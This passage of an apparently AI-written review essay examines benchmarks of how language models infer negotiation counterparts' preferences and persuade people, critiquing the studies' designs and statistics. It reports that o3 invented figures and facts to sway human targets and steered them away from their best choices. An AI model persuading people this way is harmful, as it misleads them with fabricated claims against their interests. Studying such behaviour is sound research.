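| Fruit | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Energy | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.76 (o4-mini) |
| Island | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.85 (Grok 3) |
| All five | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 (o4-mini) |

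Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models generally outperform the rules in most subjects. If the table is the evidence, I would make a weaker claim, because the best model wins on Car and Holiday, ties on Fruit and Energy, and loses on Island. Even this comparison favors the models, since it uses the best of eight, selected after the results were known.

The simple frequency rule has the highest average, ahead of every language model. That lead depends on Island, where Kuru and colleagues suggest that a few issues carry most of the value and the opponents behave more predictably. Without Island, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o average slightly higher than the rule. The models were also less consistent than the rule on Island. GPT-4o averaged 0.60 there with a spread of 0.29, while the frequency rule averaged 0.90 with a spread of 0.05.

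Some models do better on the other main measure, the typical error in a deal's estimated value (root mean squared error). Averaged over the five subjects, the error was 0.17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.18 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 0.20 for the block variant and 0.24 for the frequency rule. DeepSeek R1 was worst, at 0.29. The better models may have an advantage because the frequency rule gives a value of 0 to any setting it hasn't seen, as with the three remote days. A model can reduce that error by guessing that an unseen setting is worth something, even if it understands the opponent no better.

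Kuru and colleagues argue that the task requires reasoning about mental states and "cannot be achieved by simple pattern recognition alone". An early offer shows what someone hopes for and a late one shows what they will accept under pressure, so a good observer has to distinguish a preference from a tactical concession. This reasonably describes what a thoughtful negotiator does, but the frequency rule orders the deals at least as well as most of the models without any concept of preferences or concessions. It checks whether a setting has changed and gives less weight to later offers.

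The prompt weakens the argument further because it contains instructions for doing the counting. It includes a request to identify patterns and the notes "Frequent changes mean lower issue importance" and "Early offers reflect true ideals". A model could do well by following these instructions, which amount to a loose version of the frequency rule.

A better test of the claim would use cases in which counting gives the wrong answer. One is the uncontested start date, where someone who saw both sides' offers could notice that the candidate also kept proposing an early start, and conclude that the employer's firmness meant little. Kuru and colleagues showed their models only one side's offers, so their study could not test for this inference. Another case is a negotiator who pretends to care about an issue in order to trade it away later. If models beat the counting rules in cases like these,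 without hints in the prompt, that would be much stronger evidence that they were reasoning about what the other side wanted.

### Turning talk into probabilities

Offers and conversation each give incomplete information about the other side's preferences, so it makes sense to combine them. Bayesian methods do this by assigning a probability to each possible set of preferences, then raising the probability of those that best explain what the other side says and does.

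Cui and Lin infer negotiators' preferences from CaSiNo conversations. A language model reads the conversation and scores how well it fits each of the six possible preference rankings, and a program converts the scores into probabilities. The average Brier score was 0.085, against 0.139 for a uniform guess (lower is better). A prompted 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.194, worse than the uniform guess. However, they estimated that model's probabilities by asking for an answer five times and counting the votes, so five matching answers gave a probability of 1.

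The method worked only when the model read the whole conversation at each turn. When the model scored just the newest message and the program combined the results over time, the Brier score was never better than 0.176, and the most probable ranking was right 13 percent of the time, below the 17 percent expected from chance. This may be because a message like "that works for me" means little without the offer before it.

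Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, give the language model a smaller job. It only has to identify what a remark is about and whether the speaker is for or against it. A remark can concern an issue, one setting of an issue, or a comparison between two of either. A formula then determines how probable the remark would be under each hypothesis about the speaker's preferences. For a remark in favour of issue x, it is

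P(remark | h) = wₓ ÷ Σ wᵢ

where the w's are the weights under hypothesis h. In other words, people speak up for an issue in proportion to how much they care about it.

The offer gets its own formula. The method assumes that at each stage the other side aims for a deal of a certain value to itself, and that this target falls over time. An offer is more probable under a hypothesis that puts its value close to the target:

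P(offer | h) ∝ exp(−(U(offer; h) − target)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ sets how far offers tend to stray from the target. The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to the product of both results and the old probability:

P(h | offer, remark) ∝ P(offer | h) × P(remark | h) × P(h)

Suppose the employer considers two hypotheses about the candidate equally likely. Under the first, which is true, the candidate puts 25 points on salary, 55 on remote days and 20 on an early start. Under the second, the points for salary and remote days are swapped. The candidate says that working from home matters to him. This remark has a probability of 0.55 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, so the employer's probability for the first rises from 50 to 69 percent.

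He then proposes choosing his remote days, starting early and meeting her halfway on salary. This deal is worth 87.5 points to him under the first hypothesis and 72.5 under the second. If the target is 90 and σ is 15, the offer is about twice as probable under the first hypothesis, so the probability of that hypothesis rises to 81 percent.

If he had lied and said that salary mattered to him, the same offer would have left the first hypothesis at 47 percent, so one false remark would have outweighed the evidence from the offer. Konishi and colleagues assume that people are broadly truthful and suggest that a later version could give less weight to speakers whose words and offers don't match.

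The method can also count the same information more than once. If the candidate made his true remark five times and the employer treated each as new evidence, she would be 98 percent sure of the first hypothesis before seeing any offer, and the method would be little different from counting words. The method treats a remark and the offer that comes with it as independent, although people often use the remark to explain the offer.

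Konishi and colleagues tested the method in live negotiations about building a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 playing all six parties. The negotiations covered five issues and had 720 possible deals. Only 21 of these were acceptable to at least five parties, including the two with a veto, and three were acceptable to everyone. They ran 500 negotiations for each method. The agreement rates below are for negotiations in which every party used the method, and the errors are for the leading party's estimates of the others' scores.

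| Method | All six agree | At least five agree | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, offers and remarks | 0.62 | 0.89 | 159 |
| Bayesian, offers only | 0.56 | 0.92 | 189 |
| GPT-4.1 estimates the scores directly | 0.32 | 0.69 | 163 |
| No explicit estimates | 0.37 | 0.76 | – |

Keeping explicit Bayesian estimates clearly helped the parties reach unanimous deals. The benefit of adding language is less certain. Adding it reduced the average error by 16 percent, but the six-point gain in unanimous agreement is slightly less than two standard errors, and agreement among at least five parties fell by three points. When only the leading party estimated preferences, the rate of unanimous agreement was 46 percent with remarks and 45 percent without.

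GPT-4.1's direct estimates were nearly as accurate on average as the combined method's. Yet parties that relied on them reached unanimous agreement about half as often as parties that used the combined method, and less often than parties that made no explicit estimates. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method helped because its accuracy was more even across the parties. But its errors ranged from 99 to 217, compared with 96 to 238 for the direct estimates. That difference seems too small to explain such a large gap in agreement.

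## Bargaining against programmed counterparts

The easiest thing to measure in a negotiation is how good a deal the model gets. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 language models this way by having them play exercises from business-school negotiation courses against each other. In one exercise, a recruiter and a candidate settle the terms of a job. In another, a price is negotiated for a service. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds, and each has private payoffs, including what it gets if the talks fail.

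The ranking depends on how the models split the surplus, which is what a deal is worth to the two sides beyond those fallback payoffs. Each model gets a skill score, and the scores are the ones that best predict the shares:

expected share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + first-speaker effect + role effect)

The logistic function turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and it turns 0 into an even split. The last two terms keep a model from ranking higher just because it spoke first or had the easier role.

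### Winning without understanding

Zhu and colleagues also had each model negotiate a job offer with a copy of itself, and compared the total surplus with that of 23 pairs of business students. The students averaged 87 percent of the maximum, while GPT-5 averaged 96 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 80 percent. Zhu and colleagues then added software that has the model track the other side's preferences and plan its tactics, which raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90 percent and GPT-5 to 97 percent. Because the software helps with planning as well as inference, Claude's improvement doesn't show that it had been misreading its partner. Two copies of a model may also reach a good deal because they have the same habits, without either working out what the other wants.

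In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which five leading models bargained over a single price. The tournament had 15,000 negotiations, and each model played both buyer and seller. The model that got the largest share of the surplus also closed the most deals. It opened far above cost and then lowered its price. A model that conceded quickly had the lowest share and the fewest deals as a buyer.

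A seller can benefit from opening high even if she knows nothing about the buyer. Suppose one buyer would pay up to 90 for an item and another up to 60, and the seller can't tell them apart. She asks for 85, then 70, then 55. The first buyer may accept one of the higher prices to avoid losing the item, while the second holds out until 55. If so, she has charged more to the buyer who valued the item more, which economists call price discrimination, while following the same schedule with both. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the success of the best strategies in their tournament to this effect. A model could also adjust its schedule to what it learns about the buyer, but we can't tell whether it did from its final share of the surplus.

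An agent's manner affects its results too. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), people in an international competition wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then conducted more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Warmth may encourage the other side to reveal more, but an instruction to be warm or dominant contains no information about what the other side wants. In *LLM Rationalis?*, which compares four language models with people, the models opened at the extremes of the zone of possible agreement and stuck to fixed targets whatever their bargaining power, while people adapted to the situation.

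Contests between models are useful for choosing a negotiator. But to test whether a model understood its counterpart, the tester needs to know why the counterpart acted as it did.

### A seller with three hidden traits

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues' price-haggling test, the counterpart is a program with a hidden reservation value, urgency and stance. For example, the model under test might be a buyer who would pay up to 70, and the program a seller who would accept 40 or more. Prices can range from 0 to 100, and the two sides have ten rounds. Neither side may take back a concession.

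The seller never accepts less than 40. If the offer is at least that much, its chance of accepting is

P(accept) = logistic(6 × margin + urgency − 2 × time left + reaction to the buyer's recent offers)

The margin is how far the offer exceeds the seller's reservation value, as a share of the price range. Time left falls from nearly 0.7 in the first round to 0 in the last. An opening offer of 50 has a margin of 0.1, so a seller with an urgency of 0.5 has a 43 percent chance of accepting it. In the ninth round, the chance of accepting the same offer is 73 percent, leaving aside the reaction term. The seller can also walk out in the second half of the negotiation, but only in response to an offer below its reservation value.

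If the seller neither accepts nor leaves, it lowers its price by a fraction c of the distance to its reservation value, plus some random noise:

c = 0.12 + 0.28 × urgency + stance adjustment − r × buyer's recent concessions

The stance adjustment is 0.10 for a conciliatory seller, 0 for a neutral one and −0.10 for an aggressive one. Recent concessions are the buyer's average movement per round, again as a share of the price range. The number r determines how much the seller exploits a buyer who concedes quickly, and is highest for aggressive sellers.

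Zhang and colleagues use six versions of the program, which they call families. The families differ in how strongly they react to the buyer's concessions and in how much their messages reveal. The model doesn't know which family it faces.

| Family | Reaction to concessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | mild | hint at the true stance |
| Taciturn | mild | always neutral |
| Expressive | strong | hint at the true stance |
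| Strategic | strong | always neutral |
| Stochastic | moderate, with very noisy prices | weak, unreliable hints |
| Adversarial | strongest, and 80 percent have an aggressive stance | always tense and pressing |

Suppose the seller is asking for 80 and has an urgency of 0.5. Here is its next price without the noise.

| Seller's stance | Buyer has not moved | Buyer concedes 10 points a round (Candid, Taciturn) | Buyer concedes 10 points a round (Expressive, Strategic) |
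|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliatory | 65.6 | 66.8 | 67.4 |
| Neutral | 69.6 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Aggressive | 73.6 | 77.6 | 80.0 |

A buyer who concedes quickly loses little with a conciliatory seller, but an aggressive seller responds by slowing or stopping its own concessions. If the buyer barely moves, the reaction term in the acceptance formula makes an aggressive seller less likely to accept an offer and a conciliatory seller more likely to accept. The best pace of concession therefore depends on the seller's hidden stance, which gives the buyer a reason to infer it.

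After choosing a price, the program draws a tone and a posture (ready to compromise, firm or pressing), and GPT-5.2 writes a message that fits them. Neither side's messages can change the price, because the formulas that set it depend only on the offers, the time and the seller's traits. A model therefore can't get a better price by being charming or inventing a rival offer, as it might against another language model.

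### How much of the gain a model gets

Zhang and colleagues' main outcome measure is surplus efficiency, the tested side's gain divided by the width of the zone of possible agreement. The buyer would pay up to 70 and the seller would accept as little as 40, so there are 30 points to divide. If they settle on 50, the buyer gains 20 of the 30, a surplus efficiency of 0.67. At a price of 60, it would be 0.33. A failed negotiation scores 0 if a deal was possible.

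The average score over all such negotiations equals the share that end in a deal multiplied by the average score of those deals. A buyer who always reaches a deal and gets half the surplus scores 0.50, and so does one who reaches a deal five times out of eight and gets 80 percent of the surplus each time. These buyers have different problems, so Zhang and colleagues report both the deal rate and the average score of completed deals.

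### Splitting the shortfall into three

A model that gets half the surplus may have misjudged the seller, or it may have judged the seller correctly and bargained badly. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues compare four conditions in the same scenarios:

- The model forms its own view of the seller from prices and messages.
- The model also gets a Bayesian posterior each round. This is what an observer who knew the program's rules would conclude from the negotiation so far, including a likely range for the reservation value and a probability for each stance.
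- The model gets the seller's true reservation value, urgency and stance.
- A computed policy replaces the model. It knows the rules and works backwards from the last round to find the action with the highest expected gain in each situation.

Suppose the average gains in the four conditions are 12, 12.5, 16 and 17 points. The model's total shortfall is 17 − 12 = 5 points, which splits into three parts:

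| Part | Calculation | Points | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 12.5 − 12 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Uncertainty | 16 − 12.5 | 3.5 | 70% |
| Control | 17 − 16 | 1 | 20% |

The inference part is how much the model improves when it is given the correct probabilities. The uncertainty part is how much it improves with certainty, which even a perfect observer would lack. The control part is the remaining gap between the model and the computed policy.

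The inference part may be small because the model already understood the seller about as well as anyone could. The model may also have had poor beliefs and ignored the better ones it was given. Or better beliefs may have helped little, for instance because the same offers work against most sellers. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about families in which knowing the hidden traits has little value for the buyer's decisions. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to look at the model's belief reports and check whether its offers changed when it received the posterior.

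The parts can also be negative. If the posterior had lowered the model's gain to 11 points, the inference part would be −1. Here are the actual shares for four models. Some are calculated from the others, since each row adds up to 100 percent.

| Model | Inference (%) | Uncertainty (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 130 | −31 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
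| GPT-4o-mini | −6 | 8 | 98 |

Claude Opus 4.7 beat the computed policy once it had access to the seller's true traits. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the computed policy never has that access and acts on probabilities instead. The model in the third condition therefore has more information than the policy that is supposed to be its ceiling. This makes the control part hard to interpret for strong models, because a value near zero could mean that a model planned well or that the extra information made up for poor planning.

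A large uncertainty part may also have little to do with inferring the seller's urgency or stance, because the true traits include the seller's exact reservation value. A buyer who knows that a seller will accept 40 can keep offering 41.

The result for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is the clearest of the four. It did hardly any better with full information about the seller, so better inference alone would not have helped it much.

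### What 13 models did

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported results for 13 models, most of them among the best then available. Each model played 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, and reported its beliefs about the counterpart as it negotiated. A deal was possible in two thirds of the negotiations, and in half of those the counterpart tended to be more urgent than usual. In the remaining third, no price suited both sides.

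Here are the results for seven of the models and for the simple rule that concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance each time. Belief error is the average error across the three hidden traits, and lower is better.

| | Deals reached when possible (%) | Surplus efficiency | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3 | 0.69 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1 | 0.69 | 0.218 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 0.64 | 0.271 |
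| GPT-5.5 | 99.2 | 0.61 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1 | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9 | 0.52 | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2 | 0.19 | 0.251 |
| Concede 30 percent | 99.9 | 0.39 | – |

Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in at least 95 percent of the negotiations where one was possible, so the deal rate is almost useless for judging which of them bargains best. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro reached the most deals but got only 52 percent of the surplus, compared with 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini did worse than the simple rule because it walked out of nearly half the negotiations that could have succeeded.

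The models almost never made a deal when none was possible, but this required no insight into the seller. The program never accepts or proposes a price beyond its own reservation value, so in these cases a deal can only happen if the model violates its own limit. Claude Opus 4.7 ended few of these negotiations itself, and the program walked out of most of them.

Grok 4.20 had the lowest belief error of the 13 models but only middling surplus. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher belief error than GPT-4o-mini but got more than three times as much of the surplus. A closer look at the belief errors suggests that none of the models understood their counterparts very well, at least on stance, so these results don't prove that the models failed to use what they knew about them.

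Zhang and colleagues halve the usual Brier score for stance, so a forecaster who always gives each of the three stances a probability of one third scores 0.333. The ten models whose belief errors they break down score between 0.324 and 0.364 for stance, and only three beat the uniform forecast, all by less than 0.01. The stance each model rated most probable was correct 39 to 46 percent of the time. Always answering "aggressive" would be right about 41 percent of the time, because most Adversarial counterparts are aggressive.

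Grok 4.20's advantage comes mainly from estimating urgency, where its average error was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini's error was slightly lower, at 0.19, but it had the worst results in the whole test. So either estimating urgency well helps little in this game, or GPT-4o-mini's other mistakes hid the benefit.

Belief error also stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds for every leading model, even though each round brought new evidence. Some of this could be a selection effect. Easy negotiations end early, so averages for later rounds include only the negotiations still going, whose counterparts may be harder to read. Following the same negotiations from round to round would avoid this problem.

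### Worse results with more information

Candid and Taciturn counterparts follow the same rules for prices and acceptance and differ only in their messages. The same is true of Expressive and Strategic counterparts. A buyer who ignored the messages would therefore do equally well on average with both counterparts in a pair, while a buyer who understood them should do better with the one whose messages hint at its stance.

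All 13 models did worse with those counterparts. The loss in surplus efficiency ranged from 0.009 for GPT-5.4 to 0.072 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues think that warm messages led the models to concede too much and that pressing messages made their behaviour brittle.

This is better evidence of a failure to use information than the comparison of belief errors, because the design rules out a difference in how the counterparts bargain. Something about the wording made the models' offers worse, but it is less clear that the information was the problem. Taciturn and Strategic counterparts always sound neutral and firm, so the comparison changes the tone of the messages along with what they reveal. A test could separate the two by giving Taciturn sellers messages that are as warm or tense as those of Candid sellers but unrelated to their true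 stance. If the models lost as much surplus with these sellers as with Candid sellers, the tone would explain the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the families in which hidden traits matter more (Candid and Taciturn) with those that react more to the buyer's offers (Expressive and Strategic). Ten of the 13 models did worse with Candid and Taciturn, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that models don't exploit hidden traits. I give this less weight because the two pairs follow different bargaining rules, and one pair may be harder to bargain with. The difference was also too small to be clear for any single model.

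A second version of the test used 831 real Amazon products and showed the model their price histories. The 11 models ranked much as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 and disappeared for three. For GPT-5.5, it fell from 0.072 to 0.004. A known market price apparently gave the models a more reliable basis for their offers than the seller's tone.

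### What the simulator leaves out

Zhang and colleagues did not estimate the program's rules from human negotiations, so people may bargain differently. A person who seems aggressive might answer a quick concession with one of their own, or might be bluffing. The program also has no beliefs about the buyer. It reacts to how fast the buyer's offers move, so a buyer gains nothing by working out what the seller thinks of them.

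This matters for the third condition, in which the model receives the seller's traits. A description of a seller as aggressive doesn't include the rule that this seller will stop lowering its price if the buyer moves 10 points a round. The computed policy uses these rules, so part of any control gap may come from the model not having them. Zhang and colleagues also gave models more of the hidden information about the environment, and leading models still closed only a limited part of the gap.

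The computed policy has a second advantage, because it receives the tone and posture of each message as labels and doesn't have to infer them from the text. It is the best policy only for these rules and this mix of counterparts. Claude Opus 4.6 achieved about 76 percent of the computed policy's surplus, but we can't infer from this how close the model would come to the best possible result against people.

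The belief errors are based on the models' own reports, which may not match what guides their offers. Comparing the first two conditions avoids this problem because it measures only whether the posterior changes the result.

### Selling options on a Mercedes

Lei (2026), in *PrefBench*, also used a programmed counterpart and found an even wider gap between reaching deals and profiting from them. The model sells a fixed bundle of options, such as paint, wheels and a sound system, for a Mercedes E350. It is given the list price, the cost and a rough profile of the buyer, including age band, income band and main use for the car. It isn't told how much the buyer would pay, how patient they are or which features they care about.

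The buyer accepts any price up to the most they would currently pay, an amount that falls as the bargaining continues. If the price is higher, they may refuse, make a counteroffer or leave. The seller has up to five rounds and earns the price minus the cost, or zero if there is no deal.

Lei compared three models with two simple sellers over the same 7,500 negotiations. One seller makes arbitrary offers. The other follows a concession rule, starting at about 2.2 times the list price and coming down in equal steps to no less than 1.1 times the list price.

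| Seller | Deals (%) | Average profit ($) | Profit per deal ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession rule | 72.7 | 14,774 | 20,328 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0 | 6,749 | 6,816 |
| Random | 57.7 | 6,572 | 11,392 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9 | 5,980 | 5,988 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 4,514 | 4,514 |

The models closed nearly every deal, yet two of the three earned less than the random seller. A longer prompt with more detail about the situation lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's average profit to $4,143, while its deal rate rose slightly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning switched on, earned $5,232 on average in a smaller test of 100 negotiations. Lei concludes that the models prioritized getting the buyer to accept over making a profit.

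That may be right, but Lei's price list suggests another explanation. If every option is equally likely, the average bundle has a list price of about $13,700. The cost is set at half the list price, so a seller who always charged the list price would make about $6,850 per deal, almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Flash. The concession rule's profit implies that its buyers paid around twice the list price. Its success therefore depends on the simulated buyers accepting a markup that a sensible salesperson would not expect them to accept, since real car buyers can look up the list price and few would pay double.

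Still, the models could have discovered this feature by asking for more, since they had five rounds and instructions not to aim only for immediate acceptance. But more than 99 percent of their negotiations ended in the first round, before the buyer had made a counteroffer, so the models' prices could reflect the buyer's profile but nothing learned from bargaining.

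## Finding out what someone thinks by asking

You can ask someone what they want instead of inferring it from their offers, and then choose what to say based on the answers. Moore and colleagues give the example of persuading someone to go vegan. It helps to know whether the person cares about animals, worries about the environment or spends a lot of time cooking, because each calls for a different argument.

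They call this ability planning theory of mind. It means choosing what to ask and what to say for the expected effect on what the other person believes, and therefore on what he does. Besides asking the right questions, a persuader has to imagine how he would react to each thing she might say, and decide when she knows enough to make her case. Moore and colleagues designed their persuasion task, MindGames, to test for this. (Despite the name, it has no connection to the MINDGAMES arena, a platform where language models play games against each other.)

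### A game in which telling everything fails

The persuader has eight short messages to promote one of the three policy proposals. Each proposal increases, decreases or has no effect on each of three things, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and the target knows five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three things.

In the AI-policy example, the three things are the safety and control of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. Here is a set of effects that fits the example, with +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease.

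| Proposal | Safety and control | Development speed | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 (target doesn't know) | −1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (target doesn't know) | +1 (target doesn't know) |
| C | −1 (target doesn't know) | +1 | 0 |

This target likes all three things, so it adds up the numbers it knows for each proposal and picks the highest total.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
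|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five facts it starts with | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those, and that A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Those, and that C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C if the persuader says nothing, and chooses B if she tells it everything. If she only praises A, the result is a tie, which the program playing the target in the first experiment settles in favour of its earlier choice. To get the target to choose A, she has to praise A, criticise C and keep quiet about B.

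Every game has this structure, but the values and the missing facts vary, so no single pair of facts always works. The persuader sees what the target knows and values in revealed games, but has to find this out in hidden games.

Random talk rarely succeeds. Two of the nine facts help the persuader, two ruin her chances and five make no difference. If she states n facts at random, possibly repeating herself, her chance of winning is

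P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

Here (7/9)ⁿ is the chance that she never mentions a harmful fact, and the part in brackets is the chance that, in that case, she mentions both helpful ones. The result is highest, at 7.5 percent, with six facts. Moore and colleagues used a baseline of 10 percent in their first experiment and 7.5 percent in the other two.

They acknowledge that a simple trick might beat this baseline without planning theory of mind. For instance, a persuader could state one fact per message in random order, ask each time which proposal the target now prefers, and stop once the target chooses A. The persuader wins if both helpful facts come up before either harmful one, which happens in one game in six (17 percent). A score of 12 percent, for example, would therefore beat the official baseline but be lower than trial and error would achieve.

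### A bot that only answers questions

In Experiment 1, the target is a bot with scripted replies. GPT-4o checks whether each message states a fact about the proposals or asks what the bot knows or values, and the bot replies accordingly. It answers questions truthfully and believes the facts it is told, but it never volunteers information, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

People play the target in Experiment 2 with assigned values and in Experiment 3 with their own. The table gives the percentage of games that ended with the target choosing the persuader's proposal, with the number of games in brackets.

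| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, revealed | People, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6 (about 200) | 29 (202) | 65 (about 200) | 22 (199) |
| People with assigned values | 51 (43) | 34 (44) | 66 (35) | 35 (62) |
| People with their own values | 43 (23) | 37 (57) | 94 (18) | 54 (48) |

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, did very well against the bot when it could see the bot's knowledge and values. When o3 had to find them out, it did no better than someone stating facts at random. The human persuaders, at 29 percent, did better than even the trial-and-error strategy.

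In hidden games, o3 stated 5.3 facts on average, compared with 2.5 for people. It made 4.7 inquiries about what the bot knew or valued, compared with 6.1 for people. o3 often asked its questions too late. In one hidden game, it spent its first three messages telling the bot that proposal A would speed up development and raise public trust. It asked in its fourth message whether the bot liked these effects, and the bot disliked both. Later, o3 made up numbers for the size of each effect, and the bot ignored them.

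Human participants did no better when they could see everything they needed, although this should have made the game much easier. They may have struggled to work out which facts to state, or to follow the instructions. Some won every game they played and others won none, so the average win rate of 29 percent doesn't describe a typical participant.

The human games come from an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which compared the same 124 people with o1-preview, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The model won 78 percent of revealed games, but in hidden games it scored 11 points below the people. In its first message in a hidden game, it typically gave away 2.3 facts, while people gave away 0.5. None of the people had persuaded the bot after one message, but 20 percent had after three and 29 percent after eight. The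 models hardly improved as the conversation went on.

### Persuading people

For Experiment 2, Moore and colleagues recruited 152 people to play persuaders or targets, without telling them whether they were talking to a person or o3. Targets could earn a dollar for each optimal choice.

Players left 47 of the 413 games unfinished. Moore and colleagues excluded another 182, half of the completed games, because the target's initial choice didn't fit the values they were supposed to act on. The targets made that choice before the persuader said anything, so the exclusions can't reflect how persuasive anyone was. But the exclusions made the groups small. In hidden games, o3's lead of 51 percent to 34 percent could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Its lead in revealed games is much clearer (p = 0.005).

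Surprisingly, o3 won half of its hidden games even though it now made only 0.4 inquiries per game. In most games, it never asked the target anything about what they knew or valued. Moore and colleagues also calculated that the bot, after hearing the same facts, would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2 percent of hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person, so both were winning without getting the right facts across.

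Some of this success comes from ties between options. In the AI-policy example, a target who learns that A speeds up development has no reason to prefer A to C or C to A. The bot sticks with C, but a person loses nothing by choosing what the other player wants. In 20 percent of games, the human target and the bot made different choices that were equally good given the information available.

People also volunteer information. A target who asks which option is best for the environment reveals something she values. But this can't be the whole explanation, because if persuaders had used such hints to pick the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot too.

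The persuaders must also have won people over in ways that don't work on the bot. In one conversation about school lunches, a target preferred a proposal that would give students more choice. o3 replied that too much choice leads children to throw away up to a fifth of their trays, which would wipe out most of the savings. The game had given o3 no information about waste, but the target soon switched to o3's proposal.

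Moore and colleagues found that people never chose worse than the bot would have, and sometimes chose better. They take this as a sign that o3's wins weren't due to human error. I think the bot is too low a standard, because it often keeps a first choice based on half the facts. The game's rules ensure that the persuader's proposal is never the best one for a fully informed target, so every successful persuader steered someone away from their best option. Targets earned an average bonus of just nine cents.

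Experiment 3 had 79 participants, and the targets first answered a survey about their own values. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about. Of 422 games, players left 52 unfinished, and Moore and colleagues excluded 224 because the target's first choice didn't match the survey, leaving 146. The 94 percent win rate for o3 in revealed games is 17 wins out of 18. Its lead over human persuaders in those games narrowly misses significance after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), but is significant when the excluded games are included. In hidden games, there was no clear difference between o3 and human persuaders. The experiment recorded only which proposal people chose at the end of the game, and they may not have kept that view for long.

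An AI system can therefore be good at persuading people without knowing much about the person it is talking to.

### Why o3 didn't ask enough

Moore and colleagues suggest that people have a causal theory of mind, while o3 has an associative one. People understand that beliefs and desires produce behaviour, so they try to find out what someone believes in order to change what that person does. On this account, o3 instead links observable cues to likely behaviour. For example, it may have learned that people choose options with more of what they like. This is enough when the game lists the target's likes, but it gives o3 no reason to try to find them out when they are hidden.

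The researchers concede that the results have other possible explanations. o3 may be bad at planning several steps ahead, holding information in memory or tracking who knows what. The bot may be too unhelpful, or GPT-4o may misread the persuader's messages.

o3 won 65 percent of revealed games, which involve the same nine facts and the same classifier, so memory and misreading seem unlikely to explain much of its drop to 6 percent. A human rater who checked 74 messages agreed with GPT-4o on whether they stated a fact in 89 percent of cases, and on whether they asked about the target's knowledge or values in 95 percent. GPT-4o missed 3 of the 17 messages that asked about knowledge or values. Such errors add noise, but not enough to explain the drop.

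The bot's unhelpfulness is a better explanation. Language models learn mostly from text by people who are trying to be understood, and the bot makes no such effort. However, o3 didn't convey the right facts to talkative human targets either. That doesn't rule out the explanation, since people gave in sooner and o3 may not have needed those facts to persuade them.

The best evidence about planning comes from variants of the hidden game in the 2025 study. o1-preview won about 20 percent of ordinary hidden games, and suggesting that it ask questions didn't help. After it read an example of a perfectly played game, it won 60 percent. When the instructions replaced free conversation with a menu of moves that included asking what the target knew and valued, it won 80 percent, about the same as in revealed games.

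If o1-preview couldn't represent how beliefs and desires cause choices, a menu shouldn't have helped it this much. It could apparently use the answers but didn't plan to get them. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, which seems right, but failing to ask is a narrower problem than lacking a causal model of other people.

These results call for caution too, because each variant had only 20 games and the menu also removed the need for GPT-4o to interpret messages. DeepSeek R1 improved only with the menu. Models without extended reasoning asked more questions in every variant but won no more games, so they also had trouble using the answers. The researchers report these variants only for the older models, so we don't know whether a menu would have helped o3.

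### Changing beliefs without talking

People also form beliefs from what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the task in the story of Sally's marble. The model has to cause someone to be wrong about where an object is, rather than predict where she will look for it.

For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe the laptop is in the break room when it is actually at reception. The solution is to move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and only then take the laptop to reception. Harder tasks combine up to three such goals or involve one person's beliefs about another's beliefs.

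Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. Slater and colleagues also made a question-and-answer version of every task, in which a story sets up the same beliefs and the model answers questions about it. These are the percentages of the 440 false-belief tasks that each passed, calculated from the reported counts and differences.

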